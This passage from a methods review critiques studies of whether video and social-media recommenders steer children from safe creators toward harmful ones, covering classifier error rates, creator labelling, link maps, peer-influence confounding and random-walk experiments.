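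Precision may have been better than this on Zhou and colleagues' live feeds. To save computing time, they ran a version on those feeds that looked only at the first ten seconds of each video. In testing, this version wrongly flagged 4.57% of harmless videos, but it flagged only 2.90% of all videos on one account in October 2025, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower on that feed. The harmless test videos were probably harder to tell from harmful ones than ordinary videos are, because they came from feeds that the researchers had steered towards harmful material. A further test on 1,000 videos from live feeds doesn't show whether precision was better on ordinary feeds, because its published figures imply that about half of those videos were harmful too.

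The usual correction for a classifier's errors fails here. It estimates the true share as (q − f) / (r − f), where q is the share of videos flagged, f is the false positive rate and r is the recall. With q at 2.90%, f at 4.57% and the faster version's recall of 91.43%, the formula gives an impossible −1.9%. Researchers therefore have to measure error rates on the feed they are studying.

### The videos a classifier misses

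Papadamou and colleagues checked their classifier on the videos they were studying. They simulated a toddler clicking at random on YouTube's suggestions, and the classifier flagged 338 videos and passed 176,619. The researchers inspected all 338 flagged videos and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also inspected 300 of the passed videos, of which 1.6%, or about five, were disturbing.

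Five misses in 300 videos, or 1.6%, implies about 2,800 missed videos among the 176,619, roughly ten for every one the classifier caught. Its recall in the simulation was therefore about 9%, although the published averages suggest it was close to 100% on the test set. The classifier relied heavily on thumbnails, which may explain some of the misses, since many disturbing videos have innocent thumbnails.

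The estimate of 2,800 missed videos is rough. The 95% confidence interval for five in 300 runs from about 0.5% to 3.8%, or roughly 1,000 to 6,800 videos. Labellers in this study also agreed only moderately, and a few different judgments would have changed the estimate considerably. Each of the five videos represents almost 600 others, so if the researchers had judged two of them mild enough to pass, the estimate would have fallen by nearly 1,200.

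In the simulation, a toddler had a 3.5% chance of encountering an inappropriate video within ten steps. The classifier flagged 0.19% of all the videos. Adding the disturbing videos it missed to the 286 confirmed ones raises the disturbing share to about 1.8%, nine times the flagged share. If such videos turned up independently, the chance of encountering one within ten steps would be about 16%, with a range from 7% to 33%.

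The published 3.5% is probably too low, but that 16% can't directly replace it. The 300 videos came from all the simulated sessions, including some that began with searches for Elsagate material, while the 3.5% comes from sessions that began with cleaned-up search terms. Harmful videos also cluster, so fewer sessions contain one than if they were spread evenly.

Missing harmful videos also makes drift harder to detect. If a classifier's recall (r) and false-alarm rate (f) stay constant, the measured rise in the share of harmful videos is (r − f) times the true rise. With 9% recall and almost no false alarms, a true rise from 1% to 6% would appear as a rise of less than half a percentage point, so a flat line from such a classifier is weak evidence against drift. If the classifier detects some harms better than others, the measured share can also rise or fall merely because the mix of harms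 changes.

### From videos to creators

The claim is about creators, so researchers must turn video labels into creator labels. Kaushal and colleagues ran their classifier on up to 50 of each creator's latest uploads and found that some creators had posted both safe and unsafe videos. They sorted the unsafe creators into moderate, high and extreme by the share of unsafe uploads, but don't give the cut-offs. They were much stricter with commenters, labelling a person unsafe for a single comment with a listed word, because YouTube offered no way to retrieve a person's past comments.

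Labeling a creator harmful because of one flagged video would mislabel many harmless creators. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3.43% of harmless videos, as PHTV-Scout did in its test. A creator with 50 harmless uploads then has an 83% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring at least five of the 50 videos to be flagged lowers the chance of wrongly calling that creator harmful to about 3%. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, but a creator whose style confuses the classifier will be flagged repeatedly.

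A higher threshold can class mixed creators as safe. A creator with four harmful videos in 50 would count as safe, yet a child who watched 20 of the 50 would very probably see at least one of the harmful ones. In a study of drift, that child would seem to have seen harmful content while staying with a safe creator. Three groups would work better: safe creators with almost no confirmed harmful videos, harmful creators above the threshold, and mixed creators in between. Views matter too, since one harmful video may draw most of a channel's audience.

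Labels of creators as safe or harmful should be dated, because creators can change. Suppose a creator posted 50 harmless videos in 2024, then 40 harmless and 10 harmful ones in 2026. The harmful share is 10% for the whole channel, zero for 2024 and 20% for 2026. The 2026 share is the right one for a child who finds the channel today, but a child who subscribed in 2024 chose a creator who was safe at the time.

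### A labelling protocol

A research team could avoid most of these problems by working as follows.

1. Fix the age bands before collecting anything, for example 4 and under, 5 to 8, 9 to 12 and 13 to 17. Label each video for every band, so that the analysis can either keep one standard throughout or change it as the child grows.
2. Record the kind of harm, its severity (absent, mild or clear) and whether the video is made for children as separate answers. Publish results with and without the mild cases.
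3. Save each video when a child or test account meets it, since the platform may delete it later. Have coders watch it with the sound on.
4. Give each video to two coders who don't know which account it came from or how far into a session it appeared. Radesky and colleagues did this by giving their screenshots random file names. Calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, and keep the disputed videos in the data, counting them first as harmful and then as harmless. Limit the coders' exposure as well: Zhou and colleagues capped sessions at two hours and offered counselling.
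5. If software labels the rest, have people check random samples of both the flagged and the passed videos, separately for early and late steps. The corrected harmful share is (F × a + P × b) / (F + P), where F and P are the numbers flagged and passed, and a and b are the shares of each that people judge harmful. The sample of passed videos needs to be large. With 3,000 videos instead of 300, and the same rate of misses, Papadamou and colleagues' interval would have narrowed to between about 1.2% and 2.2%.
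6. Label creators from what they were posting around the date the child watched, and repeat the analysis with at least two thresholds. If drift appears at 10% but disappears at 20%, it depends on how the study classified mixed creators.

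## Mapping the links between safe and harmful creators

Once the videos have labels, a researcher can build a link map, which records where the platform suggests one video or creator in a set beside another. To build the map, the researcher picks starting videos, collects the suggestions shown with each, and decides how many steps to follow and which links to keep. The researcher can then count the links to calculate transition probabilities, which are the chances that the next video is harmful given whether the current one is.

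Kaushal and colleagues searched for 20 popular cartoon terms, picked 408 of the resulting videos at random, and collected the top ten suggestions for each. They kept a suggestion only if it pointed to another of the 408, which left 630 links among 262 videos. They mapped creators in a similar way and found 114 links among 92 of them.

| Link | Between videos | Between creators |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to safe | 498 | 94 |
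| Safe to unsafe | 9 | 14 |
| Unsafe to safe | 6 | 5 |
| Unsafe to unsafe | 117 | 1 |

Only 9 of the 507 links from safe videos (1.8%) led to unsafe ones, but 117 of the 123 links from unsafe videos (95%) led to other unsafe ones. Kaushal and colleagues concluded that a child who strayed into unsafe videos would stay there because of YouTube's suggestions. They contradict themselves on how likely a child is to stray in the first place, calling the move from a safe video to an unsafe one "highly likely" in their introduction and rare in their results.

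### From link counts to a child's viewing

Papadamou and colleagues made a much larger map. They started from 1,074 videos found through search terms and channels mentioned on an online forum about Elsagate. They collected the top ten suggestions for each video, then the suggestions for those, up to three steps out, and used their classifier to label all 233,337 videos.

To compare the two maps, suppose that a child follows links at random and that only the label of the present video affects the next one. Let a be the chance that a harmful video follows a harmless one, and b the chance that a harmless video follows a harmful one. The earlier formula for h(t), the harmful share, then becomes:

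h(t+1) = a × (1 − h(t)) + (1 − b) × h(t)

In the long run, h settles at a / (a + b). For a child who starts with a harmless video, the chance of seeing at least one harmful video within ten steps is 1 − (1 − a)^10.

| | Cartoon map (Kaushal and colleagues) | Elsagate map (Papadamou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Links from harmless videos: to harmless, to harmful | 498, 9 | 917,319, 5,951 |
| Links from harmful videos: to harmless, to harmful | 6, 117 | 14,202, 478 |
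| Chance of harm after a harmless video (a) | 1.8% | 0.64% |
| Chance of harm after a harmful video (1 − b) | 95% | 3.3% |
| Long-run harmful share | 27% | 0.7% |
| Chance of meeting harm within ten steps | 16% | 6% |

The cartoon map predicts substantial drift, with the harmful share reaching 13% at the tenth step and still rising, because a child who meets one harmful video will see an average of about 20 in a row (1/b). On the Elsagate map, the share levels off almost immediately, and harmful videos nearly always appear one at a time. A harmful video is still five times as likely after another harmful one as after a harmless one, but this effect is far too weak to produce a lasting rise.

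### Why the maps disagree

Most of the difference probably comes from the links that Kaushal and colleagues discarded. If each of their 408 videos came with ten suggestions, they collected 4,080 and kept 630, about 15%. Suppose a harmful video's suggestions are one harmful video in the sample and nine harmless videos outside it. The true chance that a suggestion leads to another harmful video is 10%, but it would appear to be 100% on a map that keeps only links within the sample.

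The same arithmetic gives limits for the real figure. The 124 unsafe videos would have had 1,240 suggestions, of which 117 definitely led to unsafe videos and 6 to safe ones. The chance of going from one unsafe video to another was therefore between 9%, if all the unlabelled suggestions were safe, and over 99%, if they were all unsafe. For the step from safe to unsafe, the limits are 0.3% and 82%. The unsafe-to-unsafe figure is probably well below 95%, since two videos found by searching for the same cartoons are likely to be more alike than a video and a suggestion from elsewhere on YouTube.

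Even 9% is well above the Elsagate map's 3.3%, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. Papadamou and colleagues' classifier missed many harmful videos, and each miss could make a link between two harmful videos look like a link from a harmful video to a harmless one. Their 3.3% is probably too low as a result. They also mapped suggestions from three other sets of starting videos. In the map that began with ordinary cartoon searches, 0.26% of links from harmless videos led to harmful ones, compared with 4.5% of links from harmful videos. The highest share of links from harmful videos to other harmful videos in any of their maps was 9.5%, in the map that began with videos picked at random from all of YouTube.

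Papadamou and colleagues themselves doubted that a map reaching three steps from chosen videos would represent YouTube as a whole. In their live simulation, the simulated toddler had a 3.5% chance of meeting a harmful video within ten steps, rather than 6%, though the simulation started from different videos. Neither map accounts for what a particular child has watched. This is typical of the research, as Yesilada and Lewandowsky found that only 4 of the 23 studies they examined accounted for personalisation.

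### What tight clusters mean

Kaushal and colleagues also ran software that sorts a map into groups, and reported a score called modularity:

Q = Σ [L_c / m − (d_c / 2m)²]

The sum runs over all the groups. m is the number of links in the map, L_c is the number of links inside group c, and d_c is the number of link ends attached to videos in that group. Q is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if the links joined videos at random. With two equal groups and nine links in ten inside them, Q is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4.

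Their video map, with 31 groups, scored 0.807, and their creator map, with 21, scored 0.816. They read these scores as a sign of well-connected communities, which is true inside each group, but a high score also means that few links run between groups. At least 81% of the 630 video links must have stayed inside a group, so at most about 120 crossed between groups. A child who followed the links would mostly stay among similar videos.

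Modularity also doesn't use the safety labels, so it can't show whether safe and unsafe videos share a group. The link counts are more useful for that. A fifth of all links led to unsafe videos, so if suggestions had nothing to do with safety, about 101 of the 507 links from safe videos would have done so too. Only nine did, so safe and unsafe videos were largely separate in this map.

In the creator map, by contrast, 14 of the 108 links from safe creators (13%) led to unsafe creators, almost exactly the number that chance would produce. One of the six links from unsafe creators led to another unsafe creator, also about what chance would produce. These links show no sign of stickiness, but six are too few to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval for one in six runs from 0.4% to 64%.

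The 117 links between unsafe videos shrank to a single link between unsafe creators. The most likely reason is that most of the 117 joined videos by the same creator. If so, a child who got stuck on unsafe videos was watching a single harmful creator rather than moving from one to another.

The 13% is the study's most relevant figure for the fear about creators, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because a creator whom Kaushal and colleagues classed as unsafe could also have posted safe videos. Only nine links in the video map led from a safe video to an unsafe one, so at least five of the 14 creator links must have come from some other kind of video link. These most likely led to safe videos by creators who had also posted unsafe ones.

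### Likes, subscriptions, playlists and comments

The claim that a child could easily move from safe creators to unsafe ones came from Kaushal and colleagues' map of likes, subscriptions and playlists. They drew one of its largest clusters with safe accounts in blue and unsafe ones in red, and pointed out how closely the colours mixed. They published no count of the links between safe and unsafe accounts, but they did report where the creators' own likes, subscriptions and playlist additions went.

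| Creators' action | Total | To themselves | To other creators in the set | To commenters in the set | To anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1,178 | 186 | 24 | 4 | 964 |
| Subscriptions | 1,293 | 0 | 27 | 3 | 1,263 |
| Playlist additions | 1,068 | 757 | 1 | 2 | 308 |

Only 52 of these 3,539 actions connected one cartoon creator to another. The commenters were much more active, and about 5,900 of their likes, subscriptions and playlist additions went to the creators or to other commenters in the set. More than 99% of the connections in the combined map therefore involved a commenter, and red and blue mixed mainly because of which viewers liked which creators.

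A child watching a cartoon doesn't usually see which videos its creator has liked. Playlists matter more, because one video in a playlist can lead straight to the next. But 71% of the videos in creators' playlists were their own, and only one came from another creator in the set. Nobody labelled the 308 videos from other people, so they could have been harmful or harmless.

The researchers built a separate map of comments, limited to people who had written at least four, with 2,373 links and a modularity of 0.973. Of the 1,129 links to safe creators, 733 (65%) came from commenters the researchers had marked unsafe, although only 9% of all commenters had that label. The four-comment minimum partly explains this, because a single comment with a listed word was enough for the label. If each comment has the overall 8.5% chance of containing such a word, someone who writes four comments has a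 30% chance of being marked unsafe, and someone who writes ten has a 59% chance. The map is evidence about what a child might read under a safe cartoon, but it has little bearing on which video the child watches next.

### How far away is too far?

Some researchers report distance, the fewest clicks from a starting point to harmful material. In *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole*, Kaiser and Rauchfleisch (2019) describe a map of Brazilian YouTube that they began for a study of politics. They started with 451 political, conspiracy and popular channels, added the channels their owners recommended, and then followed YouTube's list of "related channels" for five steps, which gave them 12,341 channels. Among these they found a cluster of sexually suggestive channels, from which video recommendations led to videos of small children.

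More than half of the channels had a path to the cluster, but most of these channels were more than ten jumps away from it. Yesilada and Lewandowsky summarise the finding as inappropriate content lying ten clicks away, which makes it sound closer than it was. They also list the study among those on content unsafe for children, but the danger Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found was to the children in the videos, because the recommender could guide adults with a sexual interest in children to those videos. The finding is serious, but it isn't evidence that recommendations lead young viewers to harmful creators.

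The existence of a path is also weak evidence that many people take it. If every channel listed ten related channels, a viewer choosing at random would follow any particular ten-jump path once in ten billion attempts, on average. Many paths can lead to the same channel, so the chance of reaching it would be higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the length of the shortest path alone. Nobody can repeat the study, because YouTube removed the related-channels feature while journalists were asking about the results.

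### Creators and accounts that lead to others

Creators also link to each other on purpose, by appearing in each other's videos and listing channels they like. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch went from 451 channels to 1,851 by adding the channels that owners recommended. A joint video could lead children to a harmful creator in two ways. Some will look up the guest after watching it. If enough of them then watch both channels, the recommender may use that co-viewing to suggest the guest to children who never saw the joint video. A map of suggestions made a month after the video would show the link but not its origin, so a tester should collect suggestions repeatedly and note when the two creators first appeared together.

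Social networks such as Instagram suggest people to follow as well as videos to watch. Digitalt Ansvar (2024), a Danish organisation, tested Instagram's suggestions of people to follow with a network of ten private profiles that followed one another and posted 85 items about self-harm. It then created two new profiles with a stated age of 13. Instagram first suggested sports stars and influencers to these profiles. After each one followed a member of the network, Instagram suggested all the other members.

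Because the researchers recorded the suggestions before and after a single change, this is better evidence of cause than a map made on one day. But they used only two profiles, and they themselves took the step from harmless accounts to a harmful one. The test is therefore better evidence about whether recommendations keep users among harmful accounts than about whether they lead users there from safe ones. It also had no comparison network. Instagram might have done the same with ten private profiles about stamp collecting, because their members all followed each other. In that case, the fault would lie in suggesting friends of friends without checking what they post.

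Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Meta announced in September 2024, deal mainly with contact in the other direction. According to *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), from the American campaign group Fairplay, the accounts are private by default and teenagers must approve each new follower. These settings don't determine whom Instagram suggests to the teenager. When 5Rights Foundation (2025), a British children's charity, set up teenage test accounts, Instagram immediately suggested accounts owned by adults. BBC News' *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* reported a similar result from the research behind Fairplay's report. Meta told TIME that Fairplay's report was "deeply subjective" and reflected a misunderstanding of how Meta's safety tools work. An account owned by an adult isn't necessarily harmful, and neither result includes the share of suggested accounts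 that were harmful.

### What friends pass on

Surveys give very different impressions of how much harmful material comes through other people. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) used a 2025 survey of 32,102 English students aged 11 to 18. Of those who answered, 34.5% had seen self-harm content in the past month, and 9,802 of them said how. Feed suggestions were the most common route, at 66.2%. Only 3.0% had seen it solely because someone sent it to them. Another 12.1% had seen it through a mixture of routes, so at most about 15% had received any from another person.

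The Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity that works to prevent youth violence, asked 10,000 teenagers in England and Wales about seeing real-life violence online. Of those who had seen some in the past year, half had seen it on someone else's profile or feed, and 25% said the platform had promoted it to them. Part of the contrast may be real, since pupils post videos of fights outside school for each other, while self-harm is more private. The questions also differ. A teenager who sees a friend's post in a ranked feed could reasonably name either the friend or the platform as the source. Both surveys measured exposure but didn't ask what the students had been watching beforehand.

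### Influence or similarity?

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observational records cannot in general separate homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, from contagion, the influence of friends on one another. Even if complete records for a school showed that children often start watching a harmful creator soon after their friends do, a researcher could not in general conclude from those records that the friends led them there.

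The difficulty arises when a trait the researcher hasn't measured affects both friendship and viewing. In an invented school, half the children enjoy being frightened. Those children watch a horror video in 40% of weeks, and the others in 5%. In 80% of friendships, both children have the same taste, and no child influences what another watches. A child whose friend watched a horror video last week then has a 31% chance of watching one this week. If the friend didn't watch one, the chance is 20%. The friend's viewing seems to raise the child's by half, but the difference arises only because friends tend to share the same taste.

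The order of events doesn't solve the problem, because the friend did watch first. Adjusting for what the child watched last week doesn't solve it either, because one week's viewing is only a partial guide to taste. Shalizi and Thomas also tested a method that uses one-sided friendships. If Ella names Maya as a friend but Maya doesn't name Ella, influence should run mainly from Maya to Ella, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. But they found the same lopsided pattern in a simulated network with no influence. It can appear when people who are named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, as popular children might, and the hidden trait affects behaviour more strongly at some levels than at others.

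Friends can also resemble each other because they share surroundings. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a separate problem from homophily, which it illustrates with two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. Both then gain weight, and it looks as if one has influenced the other. In children's viewing, an example of shared surroundings would be a class where everyone hears about the same horror game on the same day.

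Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute social influence to self-selection. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who mostly had friends of their own type and who chose between two options by copying a friend. Type and choice were unrelated at the start, and type never directly affected choice, but after 3,000 rounds the two had become associated. In a study of children, such copying could make thrill-seekers appear to have sought out a harmful creator because of their tastes, when the habit of watching that creator had merely spread among friends who happened to be thrill-seekers.

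### Designs that can separate them

One solution is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects either friendship or viewing. Surveying children's tastes before the study would help, but researchers can rarely be sure they have asked about everything relevant. Researchers can also sort the network into clusters, as Kaushal and colleagues' software did, and compare children within the same cluster, assuming these children are alike. Shalizi and Thomas think this may reduce the error but will generally not remove it.

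In some networks, the exact order in which children start watching a creator can help separate influence from individual differences. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) shows that this can work when each person is connected to only some of the others, as in a study of many separate classrooms. The method fails if everyone is connected to everyone, because the first child to start watching exposes all the rest at once. It also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both friendship and viewing, so the original objection still applies.

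*Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) studies peer influence using friendships between pupils in different school years, with smoking as its example. Suppose Anna is friends with Ben, and Ben has friends in another year whom Anna doesn't know. If those friends' parents smoke, the friends are more likely to smoke, and Ben may copy them. Anna has no tie to these families, so if she smokes more when the parents do, the influence most likely reached her through Ben. A study of videos could replace the parents' smoking with the rules they set on their children's phones. The method needs Ben's friends to have a real effect on him, and it would be unreliable if Anna's family were connected to theirs, for example because they lived on the same street.

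The most convincing design would be a randomized experiment. Researchers could recruit families willing to turn on a content filter, switch it on immediately for a randomly chosen half of the children, and make the rest wait a month. They would then compare the two groups' friends, none of whom would have a filter. Because the children were chosen at random, the two sets of friends would be alike on average in taste and surroundings. If the friends of filtered children watched fewer harmful videos, influence between friends would be the best explanation. That influence would include any indirect effect through the recommender, which might suggest fewer harmful videos to a child whose friends had stopped watching them.

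## Following recommendations at random from children's videos

A link map can only predict what a viewer who follows YouTube's suggestions would see. A random walk tests that prediction on the live site. The tester opens a video, opens one of its suggestions at random, and repeats. Because the choices are random, the viewer's tastes could not be the cause if harmful videos became steadily more common on walks that began with safe creators.

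The tester searches for each term on a list and opens one of the results. From that video, the tester follows a randomly chosen recommendation, then does the same from each new video for a fixed number of steps. The tester repeats this walk many times for each term to average out the effect of chance, then labels the videos and checks whether the share of harmful videos rises with the step number.

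Papadamou et al. and Radesky et al. both used this method on children's videos but made different choices at almost every stage. In *Many Turn to YouTube for Children's Content, News, How-To Lessons*, Smith, Toor and van Kessel (2018) of the Pew Research Center used it on popular channels of all kinds.

| | Papadamou and colleagues | Radesky and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
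| Viewer imitated | Toddler | Child aged 6 to 11 | Anonymous viewer |
| First video | Random pick from top ten search results | First unsponsored search result | One of a popular channel's top five videos |
| Next video | Random pick from the suggestions | Random pick from 12 thumbnails | Random pick from five suggestions |
| Length of walk | Ten steps | 20 screens of suggestions | Five videos |
| Number of walks | 100 per search term | One for each of 12 terms | 174,117 |
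| What they labelled | Every video visited, by classifier | Every thumbnail offered, by hand | Length and views, not harm |

### The toddler walks

Papadamou and colleagues started walks from Elsagate search terms, the same terms with the inappropriate words removed, and other children's terms, many of them about classic cartoons. The classifier flagged at least one video as harmful in 3.5% of the walks from the cleaned-up Elsagate terms and 1.3% of those from the other children's terms.

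People usually quote the 3.5% figure, which de Water, for instance, gives as the risk for a toddler who starts from a toddler-appropriate search. But the cleaned-up terms still came from a forum about disturbing videos, so 1.3% is probably closer to the risk after an ordinary cartoon search. Papadamou and colleagues call a toddler "likely" to encounter disturbing videos this way. That is wrong for a single session, but if sessions were independent, the chance would pass 50% after 20 sessions at 3.5% each, or after 53 at 1.3%.

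Most of the harmful videos appeared at the first step, and fewer appeared as the walks went on. The paper gives first-step figures for two groups of terms.

| Search terms about | Walks that met harm at the first step | Walks that met harm within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Peppa Pig | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Elsa and Spider-Man | 1.3% | 3.2% |

If every step had carried the same risk, only about 0.3% of the walks in either group would have reached a harmful video at the first step. If the walks had drifted toward harm, the figure would have been even lower, because the risk would have grown at later steps. Instead, each later step added an average of about 0.2 percentage points in the Elsa and Spider-Man group, a sixth of what the first step added, and less than 0.1 in the Peppa Pig group. About 97% of the walks ended without reaching a harmful video, so a shortage of remaining walks does not explain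 the drop after the first step.

This pattern fits exposure rather than drift. The simulated toddler was most likely to encounter a harmful video immediately after searching, and each later click was safer than the first. Later suggestions still mattered, since more than half of the walks in the Elsa and Spider-Man group that reached a harmful video did so after the first step.

The recommender may not be responsible for the first step. The paper doesn't make clear whether "first hop" means the video picked from the search results or the first suggestion after it. If it means the search result, a few harmful results could account for the whole peak. The 100 walks for each term began from roughly the same ten results, so one harmful result would affect about ten walks. The nine Peppa Pig terms produced 900 walks, so two harmful videos among their 90 search results would be enough to explain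 the 2.3%.

The classifier's errors could also have hidden some drift towards harmful videos. It missed roughly ten harmful videos for each one it caught, and 857 of the 929 disturbing videos in its training set came from the Elsagate collection. It may therefore have been better at recognising disturbing cartoons near the start of a walk than other kinds of harm further along.

### A direct test of the rabbit hole

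Radesky and colleagues expected problematic thumbnails to become more common as a viewer followed suggestions, and designed their study to test this. They took 12 search terms, mostly the names of games and creators, from YouTube's top searches of 2020 and from research on children's viewing histories. In January 2022 a researcher ran the searches on a new laptop and a new Wi-Fi router, logged out and with autoplay off, so that no earlier browsing could influence the suggestions. At the end of each video the researcher saved a screenshot of the 12 suggestions and used a random number to choose which to open next. The researcher collected 20 screenshots for each search term, for a total of 2,880 thumbnails.

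The P-value in the table is the chance of finding a trend at least that strong if there were really none. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a trend.

| Feature, mild or clear | Share of thumbnails | Trend over 20 screens | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 91.5% | None found | 0.12 |
| Visual loudness | 79.1% | Rose | Below 0.001 |
| Luxury and excess | 44.7% | None found | 0.22 |
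| Creepy, bizarre or disturbing images | 44.6% | None found | 0.63 |
| Violence, danger or pranks | 40.6% | None found | 0.13 |
| Gender stereotypes | 18.2% | Fell | Below 0.0001 |

Visual loudness means glaring colours, crowded pictures, large lettering and exaggerated faces. Gender stereotypes include sexualised bodies and innuendo. As the screen number increased, loudness rose slightly (a correlation of 0.09) and stereotypes fell slightly (−0.08), on a scale where 1 is a perfect rise and −1 a perfect fall.

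The expected rise in frightening and violent images did not appear. Radesky and colleagues suggest that attention-grabbing designs may have been so common at the start that random clicking could not change their frequency much. That is plausible for drama, at 91.5%, but frightening images started at 45% and could have risen much further.

The search terms led straight to suggestions full of weapons, monsters and pranks, so these walks did not begin with safe creators either. The study tested whether a mixed feed gets worse, not whether a safe one turns harmful. It is good evidence of exposure among school-aged children. Radesky and colleagues contrast their results with the low figure from the toddler walks, and suggest that platforms may filter videos for the youngest viewers fairly well while treating games and influencers as material for a general audience.

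The main weakness is that there were only 12 walks. Thumbnails from the same walk tend to resemble one another. After a search for one creator's name, for example, 79.2% had creepy or disturbing images. The trend tests treated the 2,880 thumbnails as independent, which makes a trend look more certain than it is. A stricter test would count the walks in which a feature rose. If there were no real trend, the feature would be as likely to rise as to fall in each walk, and it would have to move in the same direction in at least ten of the 12 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

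The results that showed no change are also uncertain. Even if all 2,880 thumbnails had been independent, the study would probably have missed a five-point rise in frightening images between the first screen and the last. Detecting rare harms takes far more walks: a tester would need about 2,300 independent walks to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful share of videos watched from 1% at an early step to 2% at a late one.

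### Walks towards popular videos

The walks that Smith and colleagues ran in the summer of 2018 trended toward longer and more viewed videos, but not toward more harmful ones. The starting videos averaged nine and a half minutes and just over 8 million views. By the fifth video, the averages were nearly 15 minutes and more than 40 million views.

About two-thirds of the rise in views came at the first suggestion, when the walk moved from a video the researchers had picked to one YouTube had picked. Testers have to allow for this starting-point effect in any walk. But length and popularity both kept rising after that, so a few random steps can reveal drift when the change is large and the sample is big enough.

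Smith and colleagues did not check whether the videos were safe for children, but their finding may help explain why the toddler walks became safer. Disturbing Elsagate videos had fewer views than suitable ones, so a walk that moves towards popular videos would tend to move away from disturbing ones. In the 2018 walks, YouTube recommended a compilation of nursery songs most often (615 times), and 11 of the 50 most recommended videos were for small children.

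In a survey in the same report, 61% of parents who let a child of 11 or under watch YouTube said the child had come across something unsuitable there. This is compatible with low percentages in random walks, since small risks add up over years of viewing.

Yesilada and Lewandowsky point out that many of the studies in their review used random walks and so did not account for personalisation. In one of the four studies on children, Stöcker and Preuss simulated viewers and blamed autoplay in particular. They described unsuitable recommendations as collateral damage from a system designed for other purposes. Yesilada and Lewandowsky assumed that all 23 studies were of equal quality, so their tally of studies for and against the recommender gives weak designs as much weight as strong ones. Their literature search ended in December 2020, before Radesky and colleagues ran their walks.

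### Newer walks

Researchers still use random walks and close variants, but recent studies mostly measure something other than harm to children. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes software that opened a random French news video and then let autoplay choose the next four, watching each for about five minutes. It ran 180 sessions a day for 12 weeks before the 2022 presidential election. The same design would suit a study of toddlers, since a small child who doesn't touch the tablet also watches whatever autoplay selects.

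*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025) compared long videos with Shorts. Average toxicity stayed close to zero in the long videos, although it rose among the more toxic ones. In Shorts, it rose consistently as more recommendations were followed, at all three waiting times tested. The paper attributes this increase to the algorithm's pursuit of engagement, but the increase alone doesn't show what caused it. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm to small children, because a score based on words can miss a frightening cartoon with no speech. Even so, the increase in Shorts is the clearest sign of drift in any of these studies, and it suggests that flat results for long videos may not hold for Shorts.

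The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) carries a New York Times investigation into AI-generated videos in Shorts for children. Reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, which began with a nursery song, more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. The reporters reviewed over 1,000 videos in all. After they sent examples to YouTube, the company stopped five channels from earning advertising revenue, blocked them from YouTube Kids and removed three other videos from the app.

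The 40% comes from a single session, and the reporters did not publish separate figures for its start and end, so it can't show whether the share of AI videos changed along the way. There is also no good baseline. Kapwing, a video-editing company, put low-quality AI videos at about 21% of YouTube's feed in November 2025, according to LA School Report. The headline of SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* indicates that this figure is for new accounts. Comparing the two figures doesn't show that watching a nursery song doubles the share of AI videos, because Kapwing counted low-quality AI videos, while the reporters counted any video with apparently AI-generated images.

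AI-made videos are not necessarily harmful, and it is hard to say which videos count as AI-made. *Slop for Kids* (Goes Mintz and Bozzi, 2026) found that many children's videos use AI for only part of the work. Most of the AI-generated videos in the study had few views. A tester could use a random walk to measure drift towards AI-made videos, but would have to decide in advance how much AI use counts, and label harm separately.

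### What random clicking misses

Children don't choose at random. Suppose a screen offers n videos, of which m are harmful, and a child is w times as likely to pick any given harmful video as any given harmless one. The chance that the next video is harmful is then

w × m / (w × m + n − m)

If one of 12 recommended videos is harmful, a random choice will select it 8% of the time. A child who finds it three times as tempting as each of the others will pick it 21% of the time, and a child who finds it a fifth as tempting will pick it 2% of the time. Following recommendations at random could therefore understate the risk for children who are drawn to harmful videos and overstate it for those who tend to avoid them.

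Radesky and colleagues considered clicking the most eye-catching thumbnail each time, but so many were eye-catching that they couldn't write a reliable rule for choosing one. They acknowledge that picking at random may have kept them from being led further towards harmful videos. Random picking also gives the twelfth suggestion the same chance as the first, whereas autoplay selects the next video automatically and a small child may tap whatever is nearest.

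The other gap is viewing history, which a logged-out browser on a new laptop lacks. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Empire Amplifier*, a study of Kyrgyzstan, where parents feared that YouTube was steering their children from Kyrgyz to Russian. Their software first played ten Kyrgyz-language children's videos, then took eight random steps through YouTube's suggestions, sometimes going back to the homepage. University students labelled the language of each suggested video.

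Over 36 such walks, the odds that a suggestion was in Kyrgyz fell by two-thirds between the first step and the eighth. If half the suggestions had been in Kyrgyz at the first step, about a quarter would have been at the eighth. Simulated children who had watched Russian videos kept getting mostly Russian suggestions. When a simulated Kyrgyz-speaking adult had used the device first, the children's suggestions stayed mainly in Kyrgyz and the fall was no longer statistically significant. However, those devices had also built up twice as much history.

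The random steps were the same in every case, so the difference came from what the device had played before. A walk with no viewing history could not have revealed this difference. The random clicks may also have contributed to the fall in Kyrgyz suggestions, because each one added an arbitrary video to a history that had contained only Kyrgyz cartoons. In a study of harm, random clicking could make a child's interest in frightening videos look weaker just as the recommender was starting to respond to it.

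## Test accounts that behave like an interested child

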